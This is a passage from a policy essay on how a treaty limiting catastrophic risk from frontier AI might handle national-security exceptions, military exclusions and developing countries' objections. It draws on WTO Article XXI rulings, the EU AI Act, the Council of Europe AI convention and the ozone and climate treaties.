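The United States had told the panel that such disputes have no legal answer, because no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security. *Saudi Arabia* (2019), a US submission in a later dispute about the matching clause on intellectual property, set out the case more fully two months after the ruling. Its best argument came from comparing treaty texts. Some WTO provisions apply only where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" something. The United States argued that the drafters knew how to require a second opinion and did not require one for security, so a panel should only record that a state has invoked the exception.

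This is a good argument about necessity, and the 2019 panel largely agreed with it. It is less persuasive about emergencies, because the drafters listed particular circumstances after "essential security interests" when they could have stopped there. A defender might reply that a list can guide honest governments even if no judge enforces it. The negotiating record also partly supports the Americans. In 1947 their delegate said that nobody could claim a state acting under the exception had violated the treaty, but that a state harmed by the action could still seek redress.

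Redress of that kind suits trade better than it would suit a risk limit. When a state raises tariffs for security reasons, its partners can restore the balance by raising theirs. But if a state exceeded its share of the tolerable risk, rivals that responded by exceeding theirs would put everyone in more danger.

### Saudi Arabia, steel and labels from Hong Kong

A harder case for the 2019 test soon followed. Saudi Arabia had cut all relations with Qatar in June 2017, according to the trade association WITA. A pirate service called beoutQ then began broadcasting sports matches to which the Qatari company beIN held the rights. Evidence before the WTO panel showed that shops in Riyadh, Jeddah and Dammam sold beoutQ's receivers and that users in Saudi Arabia made up about 72% of visitors to one of its websites. Qatar complained that Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring lawyers in the kingdom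 and that the authorities would not prosecute the pirates. The panel found that both the measures and the failure to prosecute broke intellectual property rules, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *WTO*.

In its June 2020 report, the panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia was trying to protect itself from terrorism and extremism, as the Saudi Gazette reported. It found that keeping Qatari companies away from Saudi lawyers was a plausible part of ending all contact with Qatar, but that letting pirates go unpunished was not. Prosecuting them would have required no dealings with Qatar, and the piracy also hurt owners of sports rights in other countries. So even under the lenient plausibility test, a panel can distinguish a security measure from one that merely coincides with the crisis.

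More rulings followed in December 2022, all against the United States. In 2018 Trump had put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and his government argued that a worldwide glut of metal was ruining producers that American defence depended on. Panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye decided that the glut was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel considered goods from Hong Kong, which Washington had ordered importers to label as Chinese after Beijing tightened its control over the city in 2020. The panel took American concerns about freedoms in Hong Kong seriously, but it required something close to a breakdown in relations and found the situation not grave enough because trade and cooperation had continued in many areas.

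### Appeals to a body without judges

These rulings changed very little. WTO members adopt a panel's report almost automatically unless one side appeals, in which case adoption must wait until the Appellate Body has completed the appeal. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the ruling without legal effect for as long as the vacancies last.

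Saudi Arabia appealed the panel report on its intellectual property measures in July 2020 (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020), and Qatar dropped the case in 2022 after the two countries had made peace. The United States appealed the steel, aluminium and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023 and kept its measures. China and Türkiye had already imposed retaliatory tariffs without waiting for a ruling. The report on Russia's transit restrictions took effect because neither side appealed it, but Russia had won and did not have to change anything.

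The paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body continued in 2026. Early in the year, the United States appealed a ruling against some of its clean-energy tax credits, and China complained that the appeal had gone to a "non-functioning" body (EIN Presswire, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). Around the middle of the year, Colombia, on behalf of 130 members, made the 98th request to fill the vacancies (EIN Presswire, *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*). The United States replied that the proposal did not address its concerns about WTO dispute settlement. By September, it had blocked the appointments for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

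Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the agreement binds only those that have joined, and the United States has not. *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States also objected in November to Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs. A defendant can normally delay a panel this way only once, so Brazil may well get its ruling, but the United States could then appeal it.

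### If a rival is close behind

Suppose the treaty on frontier AI copied the emergency clause of Article XXI. In the earlier example, states A and B may each run a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 of an event that kills a million people. A learns that B is two months behind and lets its own laboratories skip some safety work, raising A's risk to 1 in 5,000. The world's total risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2.5 in 10,000. That adds an average of 150 deaths a year, 144 of them outside A. B complains, and A invokes the exception.

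A panel following the 2019 ruling could first decide whether there was an emergency. If B were massing troops on the border of one of A's allies, there probably would be. A shrinking technological lead would be much harder to describe as an emergency, particularly if the two states were still trading and their leaders still meeting. The Hong Kong ruling counts against A here, as would an arrangement like the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, because it is evidence of working relations. A government that wants to keep the exception available could therefore have a reason to avoid cooperating with its rival.

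The panel could also check that A exceeded its share during the emergency and ask which interest A was protecting. "Staying ahead" would be too vague an answer when the emergency is so far from war, but defending the power grid against B's new model might be specific enough. The panel could then ask whether the extra risk had any plausible connection with that interest. As in the Saudi case, it might accept a rushed cyber-defence model but reject a rushed chatbot that the same laboratory wanted to sell.

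The panel could not ask whether A needed to exceed its share, even though A might have strengthened its grid or offered B mutual inspections instead. It also could not weigh the 144 deaths in other countries against the benefit to A, because A judges necessity for itself. And because it does not matter who caused the emergency, A could rely on a crisis that its own race with B had produced.

Secrecy would narrow the review further. In Russia's case, the panel could rely on public UN resolutions and sanctions. The evidence that B was two months behind would probably come from intelligence, and A could refuse to hand it over under a clause like the one on information. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, no panel has explicitly settled how a state's right to withhold information affects the review. If A did refuse, the panel could accept its claim without evidence, which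 would hardly be a review, or rule against A for its silence, which would punish it for using a treaty right.

The largest difficulty is that both states can use the exception. Once A pulls ahead, B has at least as good a claim to be in danger as A had. If B also raises its risk to 1 in 5,000, the total reaches 4 in 10,000, and a panel could find that both states acted lawfully. When one state uses a trade exception, its partners lose some sales, but a shared risk limit fails if even one large developer state uses the exception for long.

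### Three ways to draft the clause

The treaty could omit a security exception. This has worked for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons "under any circumstances" and has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. But most armed forces had come to see chemical weapons as having little military value, whereas the leading powers expect AI to have a great deal. They would therefore be more likely to stay out of the treaty, keep military AI outside its scope, or rely on a withdrawal clause.

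A fully self-judging exception would make it easiest for those powers to join, and it is the only kind that fits the American position on trade. A treaty with such an exception could still reduce risk. The 2019 panel found that states had mostly invoked the emergency clause during armed conflicts or acute crises, so governments had generally shown restraint. Suppose A and B join a treaty with such a clause and both invoke it in the same two years out of ten. The total risk is 1 in 10,000 in eight years and 4 in 10,000 in the other two, which averages 1.6 in 10,000 a year. If they had rejected a stricter treaty and raced throughout, the risk would have been 4 in 10,000 every year. But the advantage disappears if they invoke the clause every year, and a race between developer states gives them a constant reason to do so. The steel tariffs suggest that restraint can fade even when much less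 is at stake.

A reviewable exception could protect the limit better, but copying Article XXI would not be enough. Drafters could state that technological competition alone is not an emergency, and they could let a few experts with security clearance examine secret evidence. They could also leave out Article XXI's words "which it considers", so that judges decide whether an action was necessary. In 2003, the International Court of Justice decided that question under a treaty between the United States and Iran that lacked those words, and found that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms had not been necessary. Such review can also reduce participation. In 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it before the same court, the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

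How quickly a tribunal ruled would matter as much as how the exception was worded. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years between its first formal complaint and the panel's report, but a laboratory can train a model in months. A tribunal for frontier AI would have to rule within weeks, and its decision would have to apply during any appeal.

Each government would probably like to judge its own emergencies and have outsiders judge its rival's. A treaty has to give both the same clause, so a government's choice depends on whether it fears its rival's abuse of the exception more than it values its own freedom to use it. In 1947 the American delegation feared abuse more. On trade, the US government now values its own freedom more, but it might reconsider if China took the lead in AI and could invoke the same exception.

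## Military and national-security AI left outside AI law

A government that invokes a security exception has to announce it, and other states can then ask for its reasons. A scope exclusion is a clause that keeps a whole class of activity, such as military AI, outside a law or treaty. Under such an exclusion, a government needs neither an emergency nor a stated interest, and it need not disclose that its programme exists. Other states can only dispute whether the programme belongs to the excluded class, and they may never learn enough about it to do so.

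The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both contain exclusions for military and national-security AI, and drafters of a treaty on frontier AI might well start from their wording.

### How the EU drew the line

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. It also does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". EU lawmakers kept this exclusion when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the current text in *Article 2 Scope* shows.

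Lawmakers explained these exclusions in Recital 24 of the Act's preamble. For national security, they cited the special needs of security work and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military AI, they also argued that public international law is the better framework, particularly where armies use lethal force.

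These reasons apply only partly to a global risk limit. Article 4(2) divides power between the EU and its member states, and it does not stop those states from accepting limits on their armed forces in a treaty of their own. International law on armed conflict mostly governs how armies fight, and it does not set how much risk of losing control of a model a defence laboratory may take in peacetime.

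The governments that wanted the exclusion were thinking more about surveillance than catastrophe. Drawing on minutes of closed meetings of EU ambassadors, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) report in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* that France's representative insisted in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. Finland's president launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in 2026. A government can consistently want its police to use AI cameras freely and still want limits on frontier laboratories, but the clause Finland supported does not distinguish between the two.

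Opponents thought the exclusion too vague and too wide. An EUobserver opinion piece, *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, objected that "national security" has no agreed definition and so invites abuse. A lawyer for the centre-right group in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues anonymously that Article 2(3) violated fundamental rights and European law.

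Some case law supports the legal objection. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments remain bound by EU law when they order telecoms companies to keep customers' data for security purposes. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU rules apply where a national measure imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. On that reasoning, a state could not exempt a private AI laboratory merely by giving it security work. But the court was interpreting an older privacy directive, and the AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private entities. It is not clear that the court would read the new text as narrowly.

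### Security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Article 3 treats security and defence differently.

Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption comes with the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a security measure that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties so require, be necessary and proportionate.

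Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention without such conditions. Its drafters took the wording from the organisation's founding statute, which gives the organisation no role in defence. According to the report, other international law still covers military AI. As in the EU, the exclusion partly reflects the limits of the body that hosted the talks. A treaty negotiated at the UN would not start with that limit, because the UN has worked on disarmament since its founding.

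The difference between the two clauses matters less for frontier AI than it might seem. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption, which is slightly unfair because an intelligence agency that relies on it must still obey human rights law. But the agency already had to obey that law, and human rights treaties do not set a tolerable probability for an accident that kills a million people.

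Article 3(3), which could matter more, excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act likewise excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test. A treaty that applied only once a company released a model would miss such accidents, whether the laboratory was civilian or military.

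Civil society groups opposed the security clause while governments were drafting it. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations, makes the most careful case against it. It argues that governments did not need a separate exemption because human rights treaties already let states restrict many rights for security if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. It adds that countries such as the United States and Japan could join the convention without being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so a promise to respect existing law would demand less of them. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, wanted to exempt security and defence activities only where they complied with human rights law. The final text sets a similar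 condition for security but none for defence.

Governments argued more publicly over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if it did, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Under the compromise, each state must address the risks from private companies but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures.

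All five governments that had made the threat then signed. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Russia and China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, and it was not in force. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

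### One model for a company and an army

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell their models to companies and the public. A model is the trained network, and an AI system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a tool for choosing targets. Much of the catastrophic risk depends on what the model can do, who might steal it and whether its developer can control it, and that risk exists whoever the customer is.

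The EU's AI Act handles systems with both civilian and military uses fairly well. It excludes only systems used exclusively for security, so a company that sells the same system to banks and to an army has to comply. The army may then modify the system and use it for military purposes outside the Act. If it removed the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, the company's safety tests would no longer describe the system in use.

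The Act is less clear about a model with only a military customer. Suppose a European company trains a frontier model solely for its country's defence ministry. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models, whereas the clauses on research exclude "AI systems or AI models". Article 2(1) separately applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. On a literal reading, the company would still have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, even though the ministry's use of the finished system would be exempt.

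The ministry could answer that enforcing those duties would interfere with its country's powers over national security, which the Act must not affect under its own terms. It could also point out that the EU treaty ranks above the Act. The company could expect the Court's 2020 judgment to be used against it, because the duties would fall on a private business. The text does not settle the matter. If the ministry trained the model itself and never sold it, the duties on models would not apply, because they cover only models placed on the market.

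Military systems can also move into civilian use. Under Recital 24, a system built for an army comes under the Act once it is used for civilian purposes, even temporarily, and whoever uses it that way should ensure that it complies. This works for an orderly transfer, such as a hospital adopting an army's diagnostic software, but not for theft. In 2017 hackers published a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built to break into Windows computers. The WannaCry attack soon used it to lock machines in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The attackers were unlikely to comply with safety law, and by then it was too late for any rule on how the agency built or stored the tool to help.

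### The risk from excluded programmes

In the running example, suppose that the civilian laboratories of A and B together exactly meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also that the treaty excludes military AI and each state runs a secret military programme with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The two programmes add 20 in 10,000, which raises the total yearly risk to about 21 in 10,000. Average deaths rise from 100 a year to 2,100, and the chance of at least one such event over a century rises from about 1% to about 19%.

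Neither government would have broken the treaty, and their published figures would still show a risk of 1 in 10,000. If worried states then persuaded A and B to make the civilian limit ten times stricter, civilian developers would bear a heavy burden, but the total would fall only from 21 to 20.1 in 10,000, or about 4%.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. Military programmes could be more dangerous than civilian ones because secrecy keeps outside testers away and some of the models are meant to attack. They could also be safer in some respects, since armies guard their secrets and do not offer their models to the public. If each military programme were as safe as its civilian counterpart, at 1 in 20,000, the total would be 2 in 10,000, still double the limit.

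The exclusion also gives governments a reason to relabel civilian AI work as military. If a state's leading laboratory was about to exceed the limit, the state could hire it for a defence project and move the riskiest training there. The more the limit slows civilian development, the more a government gains from doing this.

### Whether the exclusion brings in members

Defenders of the exclusion reply that the alternative may be no treaty. If, without one, civilian development in A and B also carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 in each country, the total risk would be 40 in 10,000, and a treaty that excluded military AI would nearly halve it. A treaty covering everything would cut it to 1 in 10,000, but only if both states joined. If the weaker treaty were certain to succeed and the stronger one might fail completely, negotiators who wanted to minimise the average risk should try for the stronger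 treaty only if its chance of success were above about 49%, and many diplomats would put that chance well below 49%.

The calculation assumes that the military programmes stay as they are. If governments moved so much work into them that the risk from each doubled, the total risk under the weaker treaty would be 41 in 10,000, slightly higher than with no treaty.

The Council of Europe's experience with its AI convention gives the defenders some support, because states that had threatened to stay out signed after winning concessions. But their known threats were about covering private companies, and none of the states that signed had ratified the convention two years later. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also expects the concessions, which exempt most private activity and national security, to limit the convention's effect.

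Aviation is a better example for the defenders. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which covers only civil aircraft, has 193 parties. But excluding military aircraft does little harm to other countries, because military plane crashes rarely kill people abroad. An accident with a military frontier model could kill as many foreigners as an accident with a civilian one.

States have also accepted treaties that cover their armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose. This is the opposite of a scope exclusion, because a chemical with both civilian and military uses stays within the treaty. By July 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria, however, used chemical weapons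 after joining. Chemical weapons are also an easy case for inclusion because they have little military value.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since the leading powers valued them above all other weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, partly because fallout was spreading across borders. France and China refused, and continued such tests until 1974 and 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union later capped their arsenals too. So the claim that no major power will accept limits on valuable military technology is too strong. But each side could check the other's compliance by detecting atmospheric tests from far away and counting missile silos from space. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it but ran a large secret programme anyway. Military AI in an ordinary-looking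 data centre may be similarly hard to check.

Negotiators could also exempt military programmes from the ordinary rules but still impose some duties on them. Under the Chicago Convention, governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their military planes. A treaty on frontier AI could similarly require each state to have its own cleared experts assess its military programmes and count the risk towards its national share. Other governments would have to take much of this on trust, but even imperfect compliance could help. If A and B each reduced their military risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the total risk would fall from 21 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

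## The development objection and who bears the cost of a limit

Most states have no frontier laboratories, so security exceptions and military exclusions matter less to them. Many of their governments worry instead that a global risk limit could slow the growth their people need, for the sake of reducing a danger that other countries created.

On 25 September 2026, four days after Norway and Finland launched their Call, foreign ministers of the Group of 77 met in New York. The group is a UN bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together with China. The group's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) calls ending poverty "the greatest global challenge", reaffirms the right to development, and criticises inequitable structures in the world's trading, financial and technological systems. A government with those priorities may reasonably ask why preventing a rare AI disaster should come before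 preventing deaths that happen every day.

### What a limit could cost a country without laboratories

States that build no frontier AI might resist a limit because they could lose from it, even though 79 of every 100 expected deaths in the running example are in those states. New models would arrive later, and companies might charge more to recover the cost of safety tests. A strict limit could also stop developers from releasing powerful models as free downloads, which a hospital in a poor country can adapt and run without paying a foreign company for each use.

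These losses could easily exceed the gain in safety. Take the country of 100 million people in which frontier AI would save 1,000 lives a year. Suppose that without a limit the world would run a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of an event that kills a million people. Reducing that risk to 1 in 10,000 would save about 11 lives a year in this country on average. If the limit delayed the medical benefits by one year, the country would lose 1,000 lives and need about 90 years to make up for them.

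If the event would instead kill a billion people, the same limit would save about 11,000 lives a year in that country and make up for the delay in about a month. The development objection is therefore strong against strict limits on moderately large disasters and weak against limits on the very worst ones. Its strength also depends on how much a limit would delay. Software that reads chest X-rays does not need the most capable model, and shortages of electricity and nurses may hold it back more than any treaty would. But a limit could delay a cure that only a future model could find.

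Governments also fear that a limit set now would make the current leaders' advantage permanent. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. India has always called this discriminatory and has never joined. Nearly all other states accepted the unequal terms, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

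Whether a limit on AI would have this effect depends on its form. If states agreed not to build models beyond a certain capability threshold, A and B would have to stop there while others could still catch up. That would threaten the American lead that Trump wants to keep. A total already divided between A and B would instead shut out countries that hope to build frontier models later.

### Who was in the room

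Developing countries also complain that others wrote the rules without them. In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which compared membership in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, links the 118 figure to the political pressure behind a UN vote in November 2026.

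The count is good evidence of exclusion, but it does not show that the rules harmed anyone. Most of the seven initiatives produced non-binding principles or declarations. The UN has since partly answered the complaint. When its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026, Guterres said that it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to IT-Online.

A seat is of limited use to a government that cannot afford to send experts. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the next session of the Dialogue.

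### The vote of November 2026

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes all UN members, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites the UN's press release for a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian media reported 42 abstentions. The draft was due to go to the full General Assembly in December.

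Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia, and Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those that voted for it, according to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru. The draft would affirm the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI. It also emphasises technology transfer, the digital divide, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations.

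The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before real discussion had begun there. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

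Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, did not accept these reasons. He said that some states did not want a text that gave priority to helping developing countries and that expressed concern about the concentration of technology. By his account, Russia had already removed the most disputed passages after other delegations complained about parallel negotiations, selective quotation from a summary of the Dialogue, and too much attention to open-source technology. The last complaint resembles the American one, so the dispute was at least partly about content, not only procedure.

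Two other votes suggest that the sponsor and the procedure mattered a good deal. In July 2024, 140 states supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries benefit from AI, according to the newspaper Vedomosti. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with European governments voting with Russia and China, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the American objections as strong. European governments evidently accept a UN role in estimating risk, and many had also backed help for poorer countries.

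The November vote is also weak evidence of what developing countries think about a risk limit. Only 79 states voted in favour, so at least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not. The press accounts of the draft mention no tolerable level of risk, and a delegate who supports technology transfer could either support or oppose a limit. Norway, which wants states to explore an institution for frontier AI, voted against the draft, while India and Brazil voted for it but did not join the Norwegian and Finnish Call.

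### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental law has a principle for such conflicts. In Principle 7 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share a duty, but each state's burden depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. Developed countries acknowledged a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and because of the technology and money they have. The United States said at the time that it accepted no new obligations or liabilities under Principle 7 and no reduction in the responsibilities of developing countries.

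Developing countries can argue that they contributed little to the problem, and this argument is even stronger for frontier AI than for pollution. They emitted some of the gases that damaged the ozone layer and warmed the climate, but nearly all of them contribute nothing to the risk from frontier AI development. China is an exception. It negotiates with the developing countries and counts as one under the ozone and climate treaties, but it is also one of the two leading states in frontier AI development.

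The principle does not settle what should differ between states. Governments have tried three answers.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer set the same final limit for developed and developing countries, but with different timetables and financial terms. Article 5 gave developing countries a ten-year delay if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person. Developed countries had to end nearly all production and use of CFCs, the best-known of these substances, by 1996, and developing countries had to do so by 2010.

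China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help, so in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Through it, developed countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory to other chemicals. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Developed and developing countries hold seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups. The parties also recognised in Article 5 that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this help.

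In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, governments varied the limit itself by level of development. Developed countries accepted binding targets that would have cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average, while developing countries accepted none. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any agreement of this kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. By about 2006 China, which had no Kyoto limit, was emitting more carbon dioxide than any other country.

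Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, so the limits still differ between countries. Developed countries should take the lead and must provide finance, and developing countries that need it get more flexibility in reporting. Letting governments choose brought in nearly every state, but their combined targets have never been enough to meet the agreement's temperature goal. The United States joined, but in 2017 Trump announced its first withdrawal, complaining that China could keep increasing its emissions for years.

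### Dividing the tolerable risk

States could treat a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 in a million, as a risk budget and divide it in several ways.

Dividing the limit in proportion to present activity would give A and B 50 in a million each and everyone else nothing. A and B would accept this rule most easily, but it would reward them for having created the risk and confirm the fear that their lead will be permanent.

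Dividing the limit by population would give A 4 in a million, B 17 and the other states 79. A would have to make its laboratories more than twelve times safer or do far less frontier work, and B would have to cut its risk to about a third of its current level. The other states could not use their shares at first because they have no laboratories. A country with 0.7% of the world's people, roughly Kenya's share, would get 0.7 in a million. It could host a frontier programme as large as A's only if it ran the programme about 70 times more safely than A does now. African states together have about 19% of the world's people, so they could do more by pooling their shares.

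The other states could also sell. If A bought 46 in a million and B bought 33, both could continue as before, and the states exposed to the risk would at least receive payment for it. At an illustrative price of $1 billion for each 1 in a million, the payments would come to $79 billion a year, or about $12 per person in the selling states. If the other states refused to sell, the world's total risk would fall to 21 in a million, so division by population would give affected states influence over the level.

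Such a market has serious problems. A government might keep the money while its people bore the risk, and nobody could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed most of them. Governments can measure a power station's emissions fairly well, but they could only estimate the risk being traded, and a laboratory that persuaded its evaluators to halve their estimate would need only half as many shares. A would also have to pay more than B for the same amount of development, so it would be unlikely to consent.

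A more modest rule would give A and B 45 in a million each and reserve 10 for newcomers. The EU keeps a similar reserve of emission allowances for new factories. Ten in a million would not support many frontier laboratories, but a newcomer could start without asking a rival for permission.

### If some states had a looser limit

The three environmental models would work much less well for the AI limit itself. Under a Kyoto-style treaty, A would have to stay at 1 in 20,000 while B, as a developing country, would have no limit. If B's laboratories ran a risk of 1 in 2,000, the world's total risk would be 5.5 in 10,000, more than five times the tolerable level.

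Exempting only small countries would not solve this. Emissions roughly follow the size of an economy, so exempting a small country from emissions limits had little effect on the climate. But a single laboratory with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would use up the whole world's risk budget, even if it were in a small country. Developers elsewhere would also have a reason to move their most dangerous work to exempt countries.

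A Montreal-style delay would be less harmful but would still add risk. If a newcomer could run a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 for ten years before having to fit within the common total, the total yearly risk would be 6 in 10,000 during that decade. The chance of at least one disaster over a century would rise from about 1% to about 1.5%. Extra years of CFC use thinned the ozone layer somewhat, but it can recover, whereas complying later would not reverse the deaths caused by an AI disaster during the delay.

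Paris-style pledges would have the same flaw as separate national limits, since every state could keep its pledge while total risk exceeded the tolerable level. Governments also review their climate pledges only every five years, which would be very slow for frontier AI.

So the criticism is right about the limit, because an engineered virus does the same harm to the people it kills whether or not its makers used a model from a developing country. A looser limit would also help few of the people in whose name governments ask for it. Most poor countries are not about to build frontier models, so the benefit would go mainly to China and to a few large or wealthy states that want to build them.

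### The same limit with unequal help

Supporters of a global limit can reply that states can treat developing countries fairly without varying the limit. They can vary funding, testing capacity and access to models, as they did with the Multilateral Fund. In the example of the country with 100 million people, a one-year delay led to 1,000 deaths. If cheap access and trained staff brought the use of existing medical AI forward by one year, the country would save about as many lives as it had lost because of the limit.

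Access is the hardest of the three to arrange. Malawi has complained to the General Assembly that developing countries receive too little technology transfer, according to Digital Watch. Britain, by contrast, supports developing countries benefiting from new technologies "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *By advancing investment, resilience and reform, we can expand opportunity*), which leaves companies free to refuse. Access also poses a safety problem, because a company can cut off a user who misuses a model on its servers but cannot take back a copy it has handed over. Governments could offer subsidised use of the most capable models and free copies of weaker ones, though this would leave poor countries dependent on foreign suppliers.

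Compensation is simpler if it pays for specific things. The Multilateral Fund could calculate the cost of converting a factory. Nobody could calculate how much growth a country lost because a model arrived a year late, so a fund that promised full compensation would lead to repeated disputes. A fund could more easily pay for computing time, translation into local languages and training for doctors. Developing countries would have reason to want the payments fixed in the treaty, because in 2009 developed countries promised them $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and did not reach that amount until 2022.

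Testing capacity would address Zambia's concern most directly and would also strengthen the limit. The Multilateral Fund paid for national offices that tracked the controlled chemicals and licensed imports. An AI fund could similarly pay for regional centres whose experts test models and check the estimates of A and B. Without these centres, the 79% of people who live elsewhere would have to trust estimates from the states that put them at risk.

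These forms of help would answer most of the development objection, but states such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which want to build their own frontier models, would still want a share of the risk budget, either reserved for them or bought. They would also have more bargaining power than poorer countries. In 1990 China and India obtained money because their future refrigerators could have undone much of other countries' work to protect the ozone layer. A country with no prospect of building frontier AI cannot make a similar threat. It would need help from states that can, or another way to make its consent valuable, such as joining other importers in refusing models from developers that do not contribute to the fund.

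## The accountability objection in the dispute over the WHO's pandemic rules

Money and testing centres might persuade a poor country's government to accept a global risk limit, but its voters would still have no way to remove the people who set it. Many critics of international regimes argue that officials whom voters cannot remove should not decide what dangers or restrictions a people must bear. Voters can punish a government at the next election if its health minister closes schools for too long, but no electorate could dismiss an international official who made the same mistake. Critics press this point hardest about emergencies, when officials must decide quickly, with poor information, whether people may work, travel or leave their homes.

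Democracies already leave many such decisions to unelected people, such as the central bankers who set interest rates and the nuclear regulators who decide how safe a reactor must be. But a parliament that dislikes their decisions can change the law that gives them their powers, while it cannot rewrite a treaty on its own. The objection is therefore stronger when a country cannot easily ignore, reverse or escape an international decision.

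The fullest recent test of the objection is the dispute over two texts that members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, negotiated after COVID-19.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

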